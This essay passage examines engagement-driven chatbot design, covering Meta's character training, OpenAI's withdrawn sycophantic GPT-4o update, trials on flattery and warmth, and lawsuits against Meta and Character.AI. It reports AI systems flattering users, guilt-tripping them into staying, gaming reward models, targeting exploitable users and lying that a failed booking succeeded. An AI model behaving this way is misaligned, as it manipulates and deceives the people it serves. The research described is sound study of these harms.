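B earns the higher reward when 0.5λ is greater than 0.2, or when λ is above 0.4. At λ = 1, the reward is 1.2 for A and 1.5 for B. The drift penalty then determines how far the model moves. If the original model was equally likely to write either reply, training that fully maximises the objective makes B e^(0.3/β) times as likely as A. The model then writes B about 57% of the time when β is 1, and about 95% of the time when β is 0.1.

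If λ is 0, the company places no value on whether he continues, but it still has to measure quality. Suppose it uses user approval, and people with dreams like his give the warning 0.6 and the praise 0.8. B wins again, even without an engagement target. The drift penalty offers no particular protection, because it keeps the model close to the original whether or not the original's answers were flattering.

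A company can therefore truthfully deny that it trains for time spent and still produce a sycophantic chatbot. Developers can also select for engagement without putting it in the reward, if they train several models with λ at 0, try them on the public and release whichever one people use most.

The word "engagement" can mislead, because researchers can use it for goals other than longer conversations. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one chatbot to give emotional support and another to ask for donations to charity. They rewarded the first when a simulated user had no negative feelings left to express by the end, and the second according to how much of a possible $2 a simulated donor gave. Neither reward increased with the length of the conversation.

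### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta did take engagement to mean use of the product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company trained the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 model and went through 15 development cycles between January 2024 and April 2025, making seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards.

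The paper states the goal as improving "user engagement breadth and depth". Breadth is the share of periods in a test week when the average person used the characters. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used them. The paper does not specify the unit for that amount, such as messages or minutes.

Engineers cannot train a model directly on how much people will use it next week, because they cannot calculate how each small change inside the model would affect that. Facebook had a similar difficulty with revenue and used engagement as a stand-in. Meta's team needed a stand-in for engagement itself. Its raters read a character's description and a conversation, then chose the more engaging of two replies. A reward model learned to predict their choices. The team then had its models write several replies to messages from real users, and trained the next version on the highest-scoring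 ones. Finally it used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and shifts towards those that score well. This stage included a penalty for drift, but Meta measured drift from a running average of the model's earlier states, so the point of comparison moved too.

Meta also built something very close to the λ term. It trained models to predict what a user would do after each reply, including whether the person would write again within 10 minutes. The team found these predictions too easy to game to use as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It used two of them, the chance that the user would continue and the chance of a thumbs-up, only to help choose training examples.

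After each cycle, the team ran a seven-day A/B test, giving the new version to one random group of users and the existing version to another, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The eleventh version raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and the fourteenth raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Because Meta assigned users at random, these tests are strong evidence that the new models caused more use, but weaker evidence about lasting habits, since early gains can fade, as Facebook's did with notifications. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the model updates do not account for all the longer-term growth.

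On conversations from real users, the reward model rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an exceptionally high score. Yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly moved. Version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model instead of appealing to the public, rather like the boat in OpenAI's racing game. It also used far too many emojis. There had been a warning sign, as a second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's staff and contractors, had rated the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time. From then on the team watched for gaps between the two scores and tried to keep both scores below 65%.

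That safeguard protects engagement, since people may make less use of a model that breaks it. Meta had other safeguards to protect users. Automatic filters rejected unsafe characters, messages and replies, human reviewers looked at doubtful characters, and each model had to withstand testers' attempts to make it misbehave before it was released. The team also removed identifying details from the conversations it used for training. But the team's long list of measurements includes nothing on whether people felt lonelier, slept less or became dependent on a character. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which the paper treats as an improvement, though it could equally be a sign of flattery.

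Making the model more engaging also made it worse at mathematics. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a test on which the original Llama model had scored 68.0%. This hardly matters to someone chatting with a fictional character, but it shows how far Meta had moved from the aim of building an ordinary assistant.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

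On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It described several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory, which keeps details about a user between conversations, also made the problem worse.

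Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though none of them identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The automatic tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI launched it on the strength of the users' response despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

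If this account is right, GPT-4o is a real case of training favouring flattery at λ = 0, because OpenAI rewarded approval and people tend to approve of agreement. The account comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but Meta's engineers reported a similar effect. They found that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to produce more of these pleasantries. This was one reason they kept the signal out of reinforcement learning. Meta, which openly pursued engagement, was therefore more careful with thumbs-up than OpenAI, which says it does not optimise for time spent.

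OpenAI's account does not rule out engagement as a factor. The company relied on A/B tests when it decided to release the model, and those tests also track "usage patterns", though it does not say how much these counted. But a company interested only in usage would be unlikely to withdraw, within days, a model that its test users liked. OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help, provided it does not measure satisfaction by how often people come back. The episode has since become part of a much larger argument about GPT-4o, including allegations in court that the model reinforced users' suicidal thoughts.

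### Which chatbots resemble feeds

Feeds also hold people through features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. An ordinary chatbot has nothing quite like these, because it waits for the user to write something after each reply. Meta first let its chatbot characters make pictures when users asked for them, which raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version could add pictures unprompted to liven up the conversation, and this helped to raise breadth by another 2.1%.

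Anthropomorphic design, meaning features that make a chatbot seem human, probably matters more. A character with a name, a temperament and a past gives people a reason to return that a stream of videos by strangers does not. Meta worked hard on this too, and between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies in which a character broke its instructions, for instance by taking the wrong tone, fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Users presumably want characters to be consistent, as does a company that wants those users to return.

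Meta's characters fit the analogy with feeds best. They appear in apps that earn nearly all their money from advertising, and the team, whose stated goal was engagement, chose training methods and features partly by how much they increased use. Companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants, may well fit too, since a product that sells companionship depends on people wanting to stay. But Nie and colleagues complain that Character.AI and Replika keep their methods opaque, so outsiders cannot check how they train their models.

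ChatGPT is a mixed case, partly because its versions earn money differently. The free version now earns money from each ad that people see or click, so its revenue increasingly resembles a feed's. A flat subscription gives OpenAI less reason to prolong conversations, though the company still has a reason to encourage daily use. The best evidence about ChatGPT's training concerns approval of its answers rather than time spent using it.

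Claude has no ads, so it is less like a feed, and tools for businesses are even less like one. Preference training can make any of these products sycophantic, but the companies selling them do not need users to keep looking at a screen. A coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks by itself, can work for hours while the engineer who assigned the task does something else. Its maker may charge for all of that computing while taking up very little of the engineer's attention.

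## What do studies show about the harm that engagement-driven design does?

Meta's tests show that a company can train a chatbot to hold people's attention, but not that this harms anyone, since people can also spend whole evenings on novels or crosswords without being worse off. Critics who blame engagement-driven design need evidence that it makes people use a product more, that the design or the extra use harms them, and that companies chose the design because it is profitable. Few studies examine more than one of these claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

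### Tweets and teenagers

The evidence for the analogy with social media comes from feeds, where engagement ranking does change what people see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set held the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest for that person, and the other held the ten latest from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

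The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. The algorithm's picks also left readers feeling slightly worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking. But users valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, which suggests that people engage with things they would rather not see.

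Asking users what they want does not clearly solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side.

These are reactions to single tweets, and they may not last. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms but became no less polarised, as Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023. Milli and colleagues point out that such an experiment could miss some of ranking's effects, because if ranking has already led everyone to post angrily, a person with a chronological feed still reads angry posts.

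Researchers disagree more sharply about teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt blamed smartphones and social media for much of the rise in adolescent anxiety, depression and self-harm since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book for *Nature*, replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for such large effects and found small, mixed or no associations, and that teenagers who are already troubled may use social media more. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that this figure combines social media with television and girls with boys, and that the link between social media use and lower well-being is stronger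 among girls.

Experiments give Haidt some support, but not for harm as large as he claims. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the participants' well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Haidt's best reply is that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, so such experiments cannot show what would happen if a whole school quit. He may be right, but this makes his claim hard to test. Most of this research also compares more social media use with less, instead of one kind of feed with another, so even firm proof of harm would not show that engagement ranking caused it.

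### Getting people to stay

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model pose as a user on six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies tried to delay the departure by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something left to tell, or acting as though the user needed permission to go. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

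De Freitas and colleagues then tested the same lines on people. In their experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye, and the chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. On average, people who got the polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The paper's summary reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times, which is roughly accurate, but the baseline was very small.

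Some people stayed out of curiosity and others wrote back in annoyance, not because they were having fun. Among 250 people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

Staying in a conversation for an extra minute does not amount to forming a habit, and the tactic may backfire. In a later experiment, the manipulative replies made people more inclined to give up the app and to speak badly of it. The apps also have fewer chances to use the tactic than the audit might suggest. Only 12% to 23% of the conversations in three sets of chat records contained a goodbye, though the share was much higher in long conversations.

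Other designs also raise use. In a trial by OpenAI and MIT, people assigned to type to ChatGPT used it for 4.4 minutes a day, while those assigned a lively, expressive voice used it for 6.2. Meta's week-long tests of its characters found a similar effect with far more users. The claim that design can raise use is the best-supported part of the engagement argument, although nobody outside the companies has followed the effect for longer than about a month.

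### Four weeks of conversation

The trial by OpenAI and MIT was mainly about loneliness. The researchers included Pat Pataranutaporn and Pattie Maes, who had warned about addictive chatbots. For 28 days, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The team randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a lively one, and asked them to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

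By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused either change. People who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so a bad month could have caused the heavier use rather than resulted from it.

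The randomised comparisons are more trustworthy, and they don't fit the critics' expectations very well. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. They were also less emotionally dependent, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the lively, more human one. These advantages faded among heavy users, for whom the neutral voice, but not the lively one, was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text.

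Because the trial compared people for the same amount of use, its result leaves out any harm that a lively voice does by keeping people talking. The trial is better at testing whether a voice is bad for people per minute of use than whether an engaging product is bad for them overall.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the design more precisely. In one of Meta's Llama models, they found a pattern of internal numbers that goes with seeking a relationship through jokes, claims of feeling, personal disclosures and interest in the user. Adding or subtracting some of this pattern while the model writes makes it warmer or colder. The team made five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four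 weeks.

Warmth made users more attached. People who used the warmer versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and their desire for future AI companionship was nearly 6 points higher. But the pleasure wore off. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more after a month. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimated that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

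Attachment peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to about +0.5 and fell at +1, where its displays of feeling may have put people off. The median model released in 2025 scored about +0.3 on the same scale, so ordinary assistants are already closer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to neutral.

Yet warmth had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety and general well-being, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Any difference in loneliness and social contact between the warm and cold groups was too small to distinguish from chance. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect over a month.

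The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People assigned to discuss their emotions ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those assigned to discuss British politics. But compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotion group was no worse off and the politics group had improved. This comparison was not randomised. If it holds, a month of discussing emotions with a chatbot did people no direct harm, but they would have benefited more from spending that time discussing politics with it.

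Tristan Harris came close to describing feeds as a product that people increasingly want but that does them no good. That complaint is reasonable but much milder than most of his examples.

### The effect of flattery

The evidence of harm is stronger for sycophancy, where trials can separate the effects of what a chatbot says from the effects of how long people use it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time, although the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case.

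Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel they had had with someone with a chatbot. Half used a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as justified. Compared with the others, they were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by half a point. They also trusted the chatbot more, and many described it as objective. They rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

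The same design seems to produce both harm and engagement, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery. The other half of the participants got a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", rather than a neutral one, so some of the gap must come from being told off. The study also measured what people said they would do about a past quarrel, not whether anyone apologised.

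*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) largely fixed this problem by using a chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed as its main comparison. Several of the same researchers took part, including Cheng. In a side study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. So flattery may affect conflicts less than the first experiments implied.

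The main trial in the 2026 paper followed 1,364 American participants for three weeks. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations). They were also nearly as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues think these people had begun to judge their friends against the chatbot, because they felt almost as well understood by it as by the people they knew.

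The flattered group spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, and they found no significant effect on the main measures of humility, self-regard and feeling understood by other people. In the dilemmas, the user was doing something possibly unwise, which is when flattery is most likely to do harm. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that a common feature of chatbots makes ordinary users' lives slightly worse.

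This evidence doesn't fit the engagement argument well, though. Both groups had the same number of conversations, so the harm came from what the chatbot said rather than from extra hours of use. A company could cause the same harm even if it limited everyone to ten minutes a day.

Users may not want companies to remove the flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, 55% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, though they didn't rate its advice as more useful.

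### Harms too rare for a trial

A study can find a small average effect and still miss the rare cases that worry people most. Suppose a chatbot's design drives one user in 10,000 into a mental health crisis (an invented rate). A trial with 2,000 people would have about an 80% chance of including no such case. More than a quarter of American adults now turn to chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, according to a study cited in *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026). That is roughly 70 million people, so the same rate would mean about 7,000 crises.

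Researchers depend on cases to study this kind of harm. In October 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reported on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* from Northeastern University London and King's College London. The paper links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts, though it allows that chatbots may reduce loneliness in the short term. The news headline made the stronger claim that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. The paper draws on existing research, so its reliability depends on those studies, and any that are collections of cases have the same limits as Zak Stein's collection.

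Interviews show why people keep using chatbots when they can see the risk. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started by using chatbots for work or schoolwork and gradually began confiding in them. One man, who had given up therapy partly because of the cost, built a romantic partner in ChatGPT. He told the researchers that his heart rate rose even though he knew it was a program. When he cut down, he noticed what he called withdrawal. A woman said the chatbot's endless follow-up questions had made her "spiral worse" until a human therapist resolved the problem.

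The same people valued having someone, or something, to talk to immediately, cheaply and without shame. Several could not afford therapy, and others did not want to wear out their friends. For them, the alternative to a flattering chatbot was often no help, and none of the month-long trials properly compared the two. The eighteen people's experiences show that chatbots can both help and harm the same person, but they cannot show how common either outcome is, because the group was small and everyone in it had chosen to use chatbots in this way.

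### Did profit cause the design?

Several of those participants blamed the companies. One said that the questions at the end of every reply were a trick borrowed from social media, and another complained that the chatbot always had to have the last word. Vecchione and colleagues agree, and they assume in their title that these products are "engagement-optimized". But users cannot see why a chatbot asks another question. Vecchione and colleagues accept that sycophancy may emerge from training without anyone choosing it, but argue that companies are still responsible because they can foresee the result.

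Two laboratory studies show how such behaviour could emerge. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small, already safety-trained Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted the model, acting as a therapist, to approve of things like drug-taking or theft, and gave a thumbs-up when it did. Within a few rounds of retraining, the model was encouraging such behaviour.

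When only 2% of the simulated users would reward bad advice, the model learned to identify them from clues in the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible answers. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. Attempts to prevent it had mixed results. In a booking task, the model had learned to lie that a failed booking had gone through. After the team filtered such lies out of the training data, the model tried to talk users out of travelling.

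The experiment used only simulated users, whom the researchers had written to be exploitable, so it cannot measure how often this happens in actual products. It still makes OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in 2025 less surprising. It also shows why an average can mislead, since a model that misbehaves with one user in fifty will look fine in most trials.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, added competition. They had two small models write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, showed competing versions to 20 simulated people, and trained each model on the versions that won. The models got better at winning. They also made more false or harmful statements in about nine comparisons out of ten, despite instructions to stay truthful. The summary's most striking figure is a 189% rise in disinformation on social media, but the underlying rates are low, and one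 model improved. These are the rates after the more elaborate of the two training methods:

| Model and task | Problem | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
| Llama, social media | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |
| Qwen, elections | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% |
| Llama, sales | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |

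El and Zou's summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22% rise in election disinformation, although the gain belongs to the Llama model and the rise to Qwen. The general finding still holds, and in a test with real people, the trained Llama model's sales pitches beat the untrained model's 56% of the time. But El and Zou studied the effects of training a model to win over an audience, not whether any company has done so or why.

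In both experiments, approval alone was enough to produce the effect, with no money at stake. Profit may still influence the earlier decision to rely on user ratings, because they are free and companies have commercial reasons to please users.

The audit of how chatbots respond to goodbyes comes closest to directly testing whether companies' motives matter. Flourish, the only app that never tried to keep users from leaving, is a public benefit corporation, a kind of company with a stated social purpose, and at the time it had no ads and sold no extras. De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for their view that a company's motives shape how its chatbot behaves. But Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in purpose as well as in how it makes money. Among the other five, advertising does not neatly predict manipulation. PolyBuzz and Talkie carry ads and had the highest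 rates, but Chai also carries ads and had the lowest.

An outside audit also cannot show whether a company asked for the clingy replies or the model was only playing along, as Daniel Barcay described. Finding out would require reading the companies' instructions to their chatbots and the test results that led them to keep a feature. Meta published some of its results voluntarily. Other companies mostly have not, but a court can order them to hand over such records.

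## How did lawyers carry the addictive-design argument from platforms to chatbots?

In early 2026, jurors in Los Angeles heard the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child. They saw internal company records of a kind that chatbot researchers have mostly lacked. In one, someone at Meta had written that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens". According to a second document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Meta required users to be at least 13. Both documents appear in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

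Cases like hers took years to reach trial. Her lawyers got her case to a jury by suing over the design of the companies' products rather than the content she saw on them. By then, other lawyers who had sued social media companies were already using the same approach in lawsuits over chatbots.

### Suing over the scroll

Suppose a girl watches dieting videos on Instagram until she stops eating. If she sues Meta for showing them to her, Meta can rely on Section 230, which protects a site from liability for publishing what other people post. Meta also argues that choosing and arranging posts is expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles, so the First Amendment bars courts from punishing the company for it.

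To get around both obstacles, lawyers sued over features that they said cause harm regardless of what is on the screen. If autoplay keeps a child awake until three in the morning, it makes little difference whether she is watching videos about dieting or kittens. This is the idea behind a design-defect claim, in which a plaintiff argues that a product's design, rather than its content or use, made it unreasonably dangerous.

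In the autumn of 2023, two judges in California allowed narrower versions of the argument to proceed. Carolyn Kuhl, in state court, held that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, so plaintiffs in her court had to prove negligence, meaning that a company had failed to take reasonable care. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in federal court, held that Section 230 barred claims over recommendation algorithms. She allowed claims that companies had failed to label filtered photos or warn users about addiction, according to MediaPost's *Meta, YouTube And Other Platforms Must Face Lawsuit Over Harm To Teens*.

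Without claims about the algorithms, the lawyers had lost much of the critics' case. Frances Haugen's main complaint was about ranking, but ranking does its harm through other people's posts, which Section 230 covers. Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications were easier to sue over, and they resemble Tristan Harris's slot machine more than Facebook's ranking formula. "Addictive design" became the main charge against social media partly because courts would hear it.

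Even the lawyers found it hard to keep content out of the argument. After the federal ruling, Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, asked how a company could get away with "a product that directs this dangerous content to kids" (JURIST, *California federal judge rejects social media platforms' effort to dismiss lawsuit*, 2023). Eric Goldman, a law professor who specialises in Section 230, "vigorously" disagreed with both judges in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (2024) and wondered whether their rulings would survive appeal. The Supreme Court could have clarified the law in a 2023 case against Google, but it decided the case without ruling on the scope of Section 230.

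Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led K.G.M. to other people's content. This was the weak point in her case, since an endless feed with no content would presumably have harmed nobody. Kuhl rejected the argument in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), reasoning that a feature can be harmful in itself even if it works by keeping a person in front of harmful posts. She reasoned similarly about the First Amendment, saying that features such as endless scroll affect people "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed".

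Kuhl's reasoning is fair. A casino that hides its clocks deserves some blame for a gambler's losses, even though the gambler loses the money at the tables. But the jury still had to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the posts, and users always encounter the two together.

### What Meta had to pay

K.G.M. started using YouTube at six and told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child. She described depression, a distorted view of her body, and trips to the school bathroom to check her likes. Meta and Google pointed to abuse at home that appeared in her medical records, and to notes in which her therapist never mentioned social media as a factor. YouTube added that she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos.

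On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta is to pay 70% and YouTube 30%. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jurors were told to ignore the content she watched. They had to find only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness, not that the apps were its sole cause. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than the law required.

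K.G.M.'s claims were for negligence and failure to warn, and Kuhl had already refused to call the platforms products. Michigan Public was therefore imprecise when it called the verdict the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products. The jury decided that the companies had been careless toward one young woman, so the verdict doesn't settle the dispute between Jonathan Haidt and his critics about what social media does to teenagers on average.

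The $6 million award is small for Meta and Google, but about 2,000 similar cases were pending. If each ended in the same award, they would total about $12 billion. Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. The companies had questioned throughout the trial whether the evidence encroached on Section 230's protections, so the appeal could test Kuhl's reading of the law.

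New Mexico instead brought a consumer-protection claim against Meta. Such claims allege that a company misled the public or treated it unfairly, often by calling a product safe, so the state did not have to prove that anyone was addicted. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms, including the risk to children from sexual predators. In August, a judge added $567 million to address what he called a public nuisance, bringing the total to $942 million. Meta said it would appeal.

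According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the New Mexico judge also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, required warnings on the platforms and, although the lawsuit began with social media, restricted Meta's AI chatbots.

The largest sum came from a settlement on 26 August 2026, when Meta agreed, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, to pay up to $18 billion to end the claims of 48 states. Some early reports said $17 billion. Twenty-nine of those states had sued together in 2023 and had kept recommendation algorithms in their case, along with infinite scroll and notifications, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026). Ortutay, Chan and Huamani write in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* that, if the court approves, Meta will spread the payments over ten years,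 set default time limits and disable features such as like counts. Families and school districts can still sue.

Lawyers now know that suing over design can cost a company billions, even though a settlement creates no legal precedent and the Los Angeles verdict may be overturned on appeal.

### The people who moved across

Lawyers first used the addictive-design argument against a chatbot in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, 17 months before the Los Angeles verdict in the case against Meta. Her son, Sewell Setzer, was the 14-year-old whose death had shown that the predicted "race to intimacy" was already happening.

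Two organisations represented the family. Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center already represented social media victims, and the Tech Justice Law Project, now called Tech Justice Law, was a litigation and advocacy group founded by the lawyer Meetali Jain. The Center for Humane Technology joined them as an expert consultant but does not specify whether it was paid.

The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* is unusually open about the organization's work on the case. Staff researched Character.AI and similar products, then taught the lawyers how the technology works and how its design had affected Sewell. They also worked on publicity and took the case to the European Commission and a conference of state attorneys general. The Center directly compares chatbots with social media, describing chatbots as the latest product to harvest attention.

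The Center also says it helps to "shape arguments around how the race to AGI drove" Character.AI's dangerous design. Although the court case concerned one app and one boy, the Center wanted the public to see his death as a result of the contest to build general AI, which Harris had been warning about since 2023.

The race to build AGI could explain why a company would release a chatbot with few safeguards, as Snapchat apparently did with My AI. It is less convincing as a reason for a chatbot to ask a teenager to be loyal to it, since a company could want that simply to keep a customer. The lawyers did not need to prove the motive, because a jury can find a product defective without knowing why its maker rushed, although evidence of recklessness can increase the damages. The argument about AGI was probably more useful with journalists and legislators than it would have been with jurors.

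### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she said had helped to develop and fund the product. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* lists her claims:

- wrongful death
- strict product liability, for a defective design and for failure to warn
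- negligence, including negligence through breaking a safety law
- unjust enrichment
- intentional infliction of emotional distress
- breach of Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices

Her lawyers alleged that Sewell began to lose sleep, struggle at school and withdraw from people soon after he downloaded the app. Its characters sent him romantic messages, and at least one told him not to get involved with other women. The lawyers said that when he spoke of suicide, the app offered no meaningful safeguards and repeatedly returned to the subject.

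Strict liability was an ambitious claim, because it makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, has argued against applying it to AI. He thinks courts see the harm in the case before them but not the benefits to everyone else, so they may discourage systems that do more good than harm. That worry is reasonable for a medical chatbot that catches illnesses doctors miss, but weaker for a romantic character for teenagers, because the character's benefits are harder to name.

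Section 230 seems to be less of an obstacle in chatbot cases than in social media cases, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own software. The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. In the social media cases, lawyers could argue that autoplay caused harm regardless of what was playing. Sewell's relationship with the chatbot consisted almost entirely of words, so it is much harder to separate the design from the speech.

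Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

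Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. She declined to give the company constitutional protection on the arguments it had made so far, which left it free to try again later in the case. Tech Justice Law overstates this by describing it as a conclusion that chatbot output lacks the human intention that speech requires.

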